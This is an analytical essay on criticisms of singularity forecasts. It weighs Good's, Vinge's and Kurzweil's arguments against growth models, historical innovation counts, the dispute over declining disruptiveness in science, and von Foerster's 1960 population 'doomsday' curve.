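# Criticisms of the Technological Singularity Drawn from Studies of Innovation, Growth and AI Research, and What They Imply for Its Timing

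## What singularity forecasts assume about growth and feedback

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological progress, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to follow or control. Forecasts of a singularity assume that progress compounds. Better tools help people build still better tools, and machines that could do research would themselves build better machines. Critics such as the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the physicist Theodore Modis and the economist Robert Gordon have responded with evidence of how innovation has happened in practice, drawn from patents, lists of historical milestones, the productivity of researchers, national accounts and, lately, AI research itself. Many of the people who gathered that evidence had no interest in the singularity at the time. How much it counts against a forecast depends on what the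 forecast assumes, and the best-known forecasts make rather different assumptions.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

*John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958), brought the word "singularity" into the discussion second-hand. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human life could not go on as before. The remark is brief and includes no date, mechanism or mention of thinking machines.

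In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

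"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slightly better one, and the next improvement may be smaller still. If successive generations improved by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first, however many generations followed.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. All but the last depend largely on better hardware. Mainly because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected superhuman minds to then drive progress and build their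 own successors at ever shorter intervals. Vinge thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would get only a "glut of technical riches" that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology, like biological evolution, uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its pace keeps rising. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. He expected Moore's law (the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip) to end by 2019. But as one approach flattens, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He saw the same acceleration in a series of milestones from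 the first cells to the World Wide Web. His best data are on the computing speed that a thousand dollars buys, which he plotted for 49 machines. By his estimate, it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

The equations in Kurzweil's essay include less feedback than his prose describes. They make computing power proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and let that knowledge accumulate in proportion to computing power. This loop alone produces growth at a constant percentage rate. To make the rate itself rise, as his data seemed to show, Kurzweil adds exponentially growing spending on computing. He argues in the text that better computers attract this money, but in the equations the spending depends only on time, so the extra acceleration comes from outside the loop.

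The acceleration also seems not to have lasted. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines projects a gain of about 220,000-fold in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts the gain since his 2005 book at about 11,200-fold. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a gain of 11,200-fold over eighteen years is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. That is still very fast exponential growth, but it is slower than the yearly doubling of 2001, whereas the formula projected that doubling would get faster.

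Kurzweil's most quoted line is that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, calculates that this requires growth of only 7% a year, or a doubling every decade. Its author thought even that rate wildly wrong for human progress as a whole. Steady growth of 7% never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that growth rates stay finite. In his 2024 book, he calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to understand.

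Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his calculation. In his forecast, a thousand dollars buys about 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s, and the world spends about 10^12 dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines then add at least 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new machines add a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil places the singularity there because he thinks the changes of the early 2030s would not expand intelligence profoundly enough.

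AI Impacts finds no clear reason for setting the threshold at the equivalent of a billion human races rather than one. The choice moves the forecast back by more than a decade, since the same curve reaches the equivalent of one human race in the early 2030s. The calculation also covers only hardware and has no term for AI doing AI research. Kurzweil argued separately that brain science would deliver the software, but AI Impacts points out that he never compared the pace of that work, in years, with the pace of the hardware.

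By 2026 several AI executives had moved from forecasting the singularity to announcing it. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" in May, and that in July both Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world was now in it. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, prints a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, and calls it evident that "we're in the early stages". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports a general sense that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up, which is closer to von Neumann's remark than to Good's mechanism. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* the scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more sympathetic and sees the "first stirrings" of recursive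 self-improvement (AI systems doing some or all of the work of building better AI systems), but in models that still cannot go on learning from their work.

### Four assumptions

The forecasts draw on four assumptions, and no forecaster leans on all of them equally.

Progress has accelerated in the past. Von Neumann's remark is little more than an observation of this acceleration, and Kurzweil bases his law on it. Good argues instead from what an ultraintelligent machine could do, so his argument would hold even if progress had been flat for the previous three centuries.

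Vinge and Kurzweil both need exponential growth in computing hardware to continue, but for different lengths of time. In a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) treats the singularity as one scenario among several, and his condition for hardware is that exponential growth last at least long enough to create humanity's successors. To count against this scenario, a critic therefore has to show that growth will flatten before then, not just that it must flatten some day. Kurzweil's date is more vulnerable, because his calculation requires computing to get cheaper every year until the 2040s.

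In Good's loop, AI's work feeds back into AI research. Whether this happens is partly an empirical question about laboratories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes the steps. AI systems would speed up research, and that research would produce faster and more capable systems and let laboratories run more of them, which would speed up research further. The loop can start before AI research is fully automated. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already helps by producing training data for the next models.

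Singularity forecasts assume that each gain yields a further gain at least as large. A feedback loop does not guarantee this, though people often think it does, because successive gains can shrink, as in the series 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Problems may get harder as fast as the machines get better. A single equation covers most of the cases.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of technology, or of AI capability, and write

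dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent r sets the strength of the feedback from the level of A to its speed. If A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r. If r = 1, the speed also doubles, so A grows by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the formula gives an infinite A at a finite date.

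If A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, the solutions are (1 + t/4)² for r = 0.5, e^(t/2) for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for r = 1.5. The table also includes an S-shaped logistic curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/100). Its extra factor, 1 − A/100, slows the exponential growth as A approaches 100, where the curve levels off.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
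|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | unbounded | 6.95 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | – | 60.0 |
| 20 | 36.0 | about 22,000 | – | 99.6 |

The three curves without a ceiling start growing at exactly the same rate, and the logistic curve starts within 1% of that rate. After a year they are still close enough for noisy data to hide the difference. By the fourth year, one of the three without a ceiling has reached 4, another is at about 7.4, and the third has no finite value. The exponential and logistic curves stay close for even longer, which is why it is hard to infer a ceiling from the early part of a curve.

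Small differences in r also change the date greatly. Starting from A = 1, the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity after 1/(k(r − 1)) years. With k = 0.5, that is four years for r = 1.5, twenty years for r = 1.1, and two hundred years for r = 1.01. Predicting a date from this equation therefore requires knowing r more precisely than most measurements of research allow.

No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect frictions in any finite system to bend the curve into an S well before the date of the singularity. They say nobody knows where that bend lies for AI research. They add that only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense, although people now use the word for any very rapid take-off. Kurzweil's forecast uses the looser sense, so a proof that r is exactly 1 would rule out a mathematical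 singularity but not his forecast.

What A measures also matters. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends from the past decade, which are growth of about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from greater spending and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms. Together, these make "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grow roughly tenfold a year. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises by one step a year, which is linear growth. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially. The same history can look explosive or unremarkable depending on the scale, so an estimate of r means little unless its author defines A.

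### Four ways a criticism can bear on the date

A criticism can rule out a singularity by showing that progress has a low enough ceiling. Vinge described such a case. In 1992 some experts thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected that single neurons do far more than people suppose, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If the larger figure was right, Vinge wrote, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Kurzweil also accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but he places the limit beyond the present century. In the table, a ceiling of 100 makes a level of 200 impossible but delays reaching 50 by less than a year and a half compared with the exponential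 curve.

Other criticisms imply a later start, because the brain may compute more than forecasters assumed or software may lag behind hardware. Vinge half expected software to lag, and thought that self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil answers that under exponential growth, even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by relatively few years. A thousandfold error shifts it by about ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by about twenty if it doubles every two years. This answer fails if the trend stops, so it should persuade only those who already accept that the trend will continue.

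A critic can also accept the forecast start date and argue that the rise after it will be slow, because r is below 1 or because some input that machines cannot replace limits the rest. The column for r = 0.5 rises without limit, but its growth rate falls from 50% a year at the outset to about 8% by year 20, and people might well keep up with that. If Altman and Clark are right that the process has begun, critics can no longer argue for a later start, and the argument that matters is about how fast the rise will be.

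Some criticisms remove the basis for a date without supporting another. For example, the objection to Kurzweil's factor of a billion gives no reason to prefer 2060 to 2045, or 2045 to 2032. Similarly, the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which refutes Good's date but is very little evidence about the feedback loop, since the loop was to start only once such a machine existed.

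### Capability and output

Forecasters also differ over whether runaway growth would occur in machine ability or in the economy, and either could happen without the other. Good's argument is about the ability of machines, while other writers mean economic output growing at rates no country has ever seen.

AI capability can grow faster than economic output because an economy needs many kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues note that cognitive tasks which still require people would become economic bottlenecks. If machines can instantly do nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour. It gets done ten times faster, but better machines can't speed it up further until they automate the last hour. AI research may also include tasks that require people, in which case the bottleneck would limit capability as well as output, but that question depends on different evidence.

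Output can also change a great deal even if the best AI systems become no more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". It requires only that existing abilities become cheap, not an intelligence explosion, so Vinge would presumably have classed it as technical riches rather than a singularity.

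Economic evidence therefore counts against some singularity forecasts more than others. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) reissues his 2005 review of Kurzweil as a contribution to the current debate on AI and economic growth. He directs readers to the part on Moore's law and demand elasticity (how far purchases rise when a price falls). An argument of this kind can be strong evidence against an explosion in output. It also applies to Kurzweil, to the extent that he claims technology in general is accelerating. It hardly applies to Good, because his feedback loop could run for some time inside a few laboratories before it had any effect on national accounts.

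## Counts of inventions and patents

If technology has been speeding up for centuries, as Kurzweil's law requires, a historical list of inventions should show more of them per decade towards the present. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, compared one such list with world population and found that innovation per person peaked in 1873. He also estimated that humanity had already developed about 85% of the technology it would ever find worth developing, which would rule out a singularity if it is even roughly right.

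### Huebner's two curves

Huebner used the 7,198 events after the Dark Ages listed in *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of important developments per year divided by world population.

Huebner compared two models of the rate of innovation. If technology has no limit, he expected the rate to grow exponentially, because each generation has more to build on. If technology has a limit, he expected the rate to follow a bell curve, rising until technology is halfway to the limit and then falling. He meant an economic limit. For example, a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic is physically possible but would never be profitable.

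The data look more like the bell curve. Huebner fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, to the yearly figures from 1453 to 2003. The curve peaks in 1873, and by 2024 it drops below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. The curve gives a finite total of events over all time, which Huebner takes as the limit of technology. On that basis, technology stood at 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He told the journalist Robert Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he was not predicting new dark ages, because a much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did.

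Huebner knew that much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed little new technology, so as a check he divided the number of patents the US Patent Office issued each year to US residents by the US population. This series peaks in 1916, though some accounts give 1914 or 1915, a minor difference. One retelling says he divided patents by the number of technical workers and found a peak between 1850 and 1900, but his paper contains no such series.

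### More inventions, fewer per person

Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. The rate per person fell because population grew faster than the number of innovations. Population rose 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000, so the yearly number of innovations had to nearly quadruple to keep the rate level.

The rate per head falls even in Huebner's unlimited model, an exponential curve fitted to the level of technology up to 1873. The curve grows by 0.7% a year, doubling every century. If the yearly total doubles while population nearly quadruples, the rate per head falls by almost half. The table converts both of his curves into events, taking the 7,198 listed events as 85% of the limit.

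| | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Curve with a limit: events a year | 26 | 36 |
| Curve with a limit: events a year per billion people | 16 | 6 |
| Exponential curve: events a year | 26 | 52 |
| Exponential curve: events a year per billion people | 16 | 8 |

A falling rate per head therefore can't show whether technology has a limit, although Huebner introduced it for that purpose. The two cases differ in their yearly totals, but sixteen more entries a year in the chronology would have closed the gap in 2000. The curves for the accumulated level of technology are even closer. In 2004, the exponential curve was at about 90 and the curve with a limit was at 85 on the same scale.

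Huebner thought that dividing by population understated the decline. World output per head and, very probably, spending on education grew faster than population in the twentieth century, so dividing by either would show a steeper decline. But output per head measures how rich people are, and is a poor guide to how many of them were trying to invent anything. Research effort would be a better denominator, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues later used it.

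### What historians notice

Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and so could not measure innovation. Huebner had already accepted in his paper that the choice of events was subjective, but argued that a list is still useful if its editors apply the same standard throughout.

Other lists give a similar picture. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes comparisons by Woodley (2012), in which Huebner's series had a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Woodley also divided the Bunch and Hellemans events by the population of developed countries alone, and that series tracked Huebner's too. So the result does not depend on one pair of editors or on population growth in poor countries, though it may reflect habits that historians share. Murray's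 figures, for instance, partly reflect how much space encyclopaedias give to each person.

Keeping one standard across five centuries is difficult, and errors could make the recent decline look too steep or too shallow. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner thinks that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. But a book published in 2004 can't include inventions from the 1990s whose importance became clear only later. Both errors affect the last few decades most, where his two curves also differ most.

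John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080. He accepted Huebner's findings within their limits, but argued that innovation had become harder to see because it now happened in the computing used to design, make and run products. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, gives Smart's example of a Model T Ford and a Toyota Prius, which are both automobiles but contain very different technology. Huebner replied that an innovation too obscure for historians to notice is probably minor.

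That reply works for a single innovation but not for thousands of small ones that add up. The long fall in the price of computing, for example, would add nothing to Huebner's count unless a historian singled out one of the steps. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested to Adler that people track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He noted that some capabilities had grown exponentially and others had not. His approach is closer to measuring what singularity forecasts predict, but it leaves open which capabilities to track.

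Patent counts don't rely on a historian's judgement, but they do depend on patent law, which the Adam Smith Institute points out changed a lot over the period. By Bailey's account, Huebner's series fell to half of its peak by 1985 but was back to 75% by 1999. Smart used newer figures and found patents per head at 95% of the peak. His comparison is fair only if he left out patents to foreigners, as Huebner did. Even then, easier patenting or more aggressive filing by companies could produce the same rise without any increase in invention. Patents are therefore equally weak evidence for the decline in invention that Huebner reports and the recovery that Smart reports.

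Smart also suggested why the decline could be real. A MetaFilter post by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, quotes his suggestion that human innovation naturally saturates as people grow richer and their needs are met. If so, the slowdown would reflect weaker demand for new technology, and there might be plenty left to invent.

### A larger count

A newer dataset has more than seven times as many entries. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to find articles on technological innovations in the science and technology pages of the English Wikipedia, and to record when and in which country each innovation first worked. Removing duplicates, fictional devices and proposals that never worked left 54,079 innovations. The dataset stops at 1999 to allow Wikipedia's editors time to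 catalogue everything, so its most recent entries have had a quarter of a century to gain recognition, whereas Huebner's had almost no time.

They find that innovations per head have risen enormously over the very long run, without the world peak that Huebner found. In the United States the figure has climbed steadily for more than two centuries, whereas Huebner's US patents per head peaked in 1916. Several European countries do show something like his pattern. Britain's innovations per head have stagnated since the aftermath of the first Industrial Revolution, and those of Germany and France fell notably after the Second World War. A historian who looked only at Europe could reasonably conclude that invention had peaked.

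The dataset also shows why world population is a poor denominator for the rate of innovation. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time have produced half of the world's innovations with less than a tenth of its people. If population doubles in countries that produce few inventions, the world rate per head falls even though nobody has become less inventive.

Wikipedia also has biases. Buera and colleagues tested for a preference for English-speaking countries by comparing their innovation counts with patent applications from 1970 to 1999. English-speaking countries did not have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than their patents would predict. But this test compares countries within one period, so it can't show whether Wikipedia covers the 1980s more fully than the 1880s. It may well do so, since many of its editors remember the 1980s. That bias would make innovation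 appear to rise, just as historians' slowness to recognise new inventions would make it appear to fall. The new count is better than Huebner's and removes most of the support for a worldwide decline, but it isn't safe to treat it as proof of acceleration.

### Harder inventions

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding specialists, administration and infrastructure. The early additions bring large benefits because people start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, but later ones need more and achieve less. Applied to research, the theory implies that invention might slow down, because a lone inventor can settle the easy questions but the remaining ones need large teams and expensive equipment.

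Tainter tested this with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), using US patent records. They asked whether innovation would stay as productive as it had recently been. They thought many economists and politicians assumed it would when they counted on new technology to solve climate and resource problems. They concluded from the results that this optimism "may be unwarranted".

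The conclusion is rightly cautious, because patents are an imperfect measure of productivity. If teams grow from two inventors to three and each team still produces one patent, patents per inventor fall by a third. Productivity has fallen if the patents are worth the same as before, but not if the larger teams' inventions are worth 50% more. Patent counts alone don't show which is the case.

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) treats each invention as a combination of the Patent Office's technology codes. As Lab Manager summarises the results, about 40% of patents have always been refinements that reuse an existing combination. The flow of fundamentally new technologies has slowed, but new combinations have kept appearing. The popular claim that fundamental innovation peaked in 1870, which Vice repeated, comes from this study, not from Huebner.

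Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people had mostly found, leaving the twigs and leaves. The slowdown in new codes fits his picture, but combinations of technologies do not run out the way branches do. A thousand technologies can form 499,500 pairs, and one more technology adds another thousand. Most pairs are presumably useless, so this arithmetic does not show that progress is endless, but it does mean that invention can continue for a long time after new basic technologies become rare.

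### The dispute over disruption

Counts give a minor refinement the same weight as the transistor. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how much each of almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had changed its field, and reported in *Nature* that the average had fallen steeply.

Their measure, the CD index, uses citations. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain the idea. If later papers cite a paper without citing the work it drew on, it seems to have broken with the past. If they cite it together with that earlier work, it seems to have built on the past. The formula is

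CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper. Park and his co-authors counted citations over five years. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1.

A paper whose database record contains no references gets the maximum score of 1 from a single citation, because B and R are then zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score from the original charts of the distribution, although the calculated averages included them. When they removed these records, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially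 for patents. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. Since records without references become rarer over time, Holst and colleagues concluded that the falling average mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the critics had used a worse database. It had about three times as many papers without references as their own database, and a fifth of the records they could match were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked, 48 were also in Park, Leahey and Funk's database, which properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

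They also repeated the analysis on the critics' data without any of the disputed papers, and average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Percentiles can make a small change look large, though, because most scores lie close together. By Park and colleagues' figures, a rise of 0.082 on the two-point scale takes a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. On their original data, with the critics' statistical correction, the score for papers fell by the same amount, which is nearly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

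Holst and colleagues also found that the decline appears even when a computer reassigns citations at random, which would make the decline an artefact. Park and colleagues object that this shuffling leaves R almost unchanged, so part of the index must follow the same trend in the shuffled data as in the real data. Without R, the index shows no trend in the shuffled data but still declines in the real data.

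Macher, Rutzer and Weder argue in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that the patent data behind the finding left out citations to patents from before 1976. This removes more references from a 1980 patent than from a 2005 one, which makes the older patent look more disruptive.

*Nature* published the critique in 2026 under a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026), and Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the journal. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the lead critics' university, still maintains that almost the whole decline disappears once the records are corrected. However, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. One of them covers 463,000 physics papers, uses a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references, and finds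 a decline from about the 1960s. Many of the studies use versions of the same index, so they are not all independent evidence, but some use no citations at all. Disruptiveness most likely did fall, but by less than the original charts showed.

The meaning of the fall is less clear. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, regard citation as a complex social practice and reject the index altogether. They criticise a study of 12 million scientists, described in Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), which found that researchers produce less disruptive work as they age but make more new connections between existing ideas. If the ageing of researchers accounts for some of the decline, that part need not carry over to research by machines. Average disruptiveness can also fall without any loss of breakthroughs.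 If the number of papers grows tenfold and the disruptive share falls by 90%, the number of disruptive papers stays the same.

### The ceiling and the date

Of these findings, only Huebner's limit would rule out a singularity. It would block Good's route as well as Kurzweil's, because even an ultraintelligent machine could not develop technology that was not worth having. But the limit follows from his choice of a bell curve, which encloses a finite area and so produces a ceiling whatever data it is fitted to. Here the ceiling is equivalent to about 8,500 entries in a chronology, of which about 1,300 were still to come as of 2004. If the rate instead stopped falling at three events a year per billion people, the total would pass that ceiling in the early 2050s and keep rising. Data that end in 2003 are not enough to show which will happen. Modis, who also expects change to slow, told Adler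 that he expected as much change still to come as had already occurred.

Huebner offered another interpretation, that people are reaching the limits of the human brain rather than of technology. He named AI among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, and the long-open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 make this interpretation harder to dismiss. If it is correct, progress was slow because people were working without AI's help, and his result would not be an argument against the singularity.

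Without the fitted ceiling, the counts support at most a slowdown in inventions per person while people do the research. That weakens forecasts that extend a general historical acceleration. It also removes some of the support for Kurzweil's date, though he calculated it mainly from the price of computing. The counts don't provide a later date. They are even less relevant to what happens once AI does research, because the number of researchers would then depend on how many computers people build rather than on population. Good's loop could continue despite a steep fall in inventions per head, as long as the difficulty of inventing does not grow faster than the machines multiply and improve.

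## Growth curves fitted to the historical record

The best-known attempt to find hyperbolic growth in history is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The year came from the data, give or take five and a half years, but the day was chosen as a joke because it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

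### Infinite population by 2026

In most species crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are different because they communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people. Fitting this model to 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

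N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles each time half the remaining years pass. The typical error over the two thousand years was about 7%.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
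| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For more than thirty years, until the mid-1990s, the forecast was, if anything, too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-ups to the forecast, includes a 1987 contribution to *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the population's growth rate had already peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, and by 2020 it was about 1%. Population is the sum of all past growth, so it stayed near the curve for decades after the acceleration had stopped.

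The curve could not have lasted until 2026 in any case. From 2002 it required the population to grow by more than 4% a year, a rate hardly any country has sustained through births alone.

### People, ideas and the broken link

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why the curve fit the historical record for so long. He assumed that before modern times people lived near subsistence, so technology determined how many people the land could feed. He also assumed that each person has some chance of finding an idea that everyone can use. Doubling the population then doubles the number of ideas found, and so doubles the percentage growth rates of technology and population. This gives r = 2 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with population in place of A, which is close to the 2.01 from the 1960 fit.

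Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several inhabited regions. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On tiny Flinders Island, the people had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population, but Kremer's theory predicts this ranking.

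The feedback loop between technology and population broke because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Better technology then raised incomes instead of population.

AI could restore this link. A richer world doesn't have more children, but it can build more computers, which would add researchers if AI systems can do research. Their work would raise output, which would pay for more computers. The systems would only have to do the same work as people, as some did in mathematics in 2026, and would not have to be cleverer. The number of computers can also grow much faster than the human population.

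If each AI researcher raised technology by the same percentage as each person in Kremer's model, r would again be about 2. But that percentage may shrink as the easier ideas run out, and population data cannot show by how much. The old curve also does not predict when AI will be able to take over research, so its date does not apply to the new loop.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found a hyperbola only between about 1700 and 2000. Population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. After 3000 BC it gradually accelerated, along a curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1693 it switched to a much steeper curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

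If he is right, no one could have foreseen the date before the switch. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the population evidence of her time. On Yakovenko's curve, that evidence pointed to a date eleven centuries later. The exact date is uncertain even with modern data. Yakovenko reports that an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette got decent fits to the data up to 2000 with each of the three dates it tried, 2030, 2040 and 2050.

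For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a formula that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The peak already looks too low, because population was 8.062 billion in 2023 and growing by about 70 million a year, which would take it past 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The steep decline comes from his choice of formula, which falls after the peak about as fast as it rose before it. The data show that growth has slowed, but not that it will reverse within a few years.

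### Kurzweil's shortening gaps

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration includes a chart of milestones in his 2005 book. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which falls from gaps of a billion years or more in early evolution to a few years between recent inventions.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the evolutionary events arbitrarily. With thousands of events to choose from, an author can produce almost any spacing. Kurzweil answered the charge of selection with a second chart, in which events from 15 separate lists also fell near a straight line.

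The physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists, and he trusts them less than Kurzweil does. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he reports that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Only one list with its own dates, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. The lists still show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but they are a much weaker check on it than fifteen independent lists would be.

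Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a different problem in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Because the chart measures time back from the present, a similar chart drawn in any other year would point to that year instead. The slope is partly arithmetic, since an event from fifty years ago can't have been followed by a gap of more than fifty years. It also depends on the listed milestones getting denser towards the present. If they had occurred every million years, the points would lie on a flat line until the last one.

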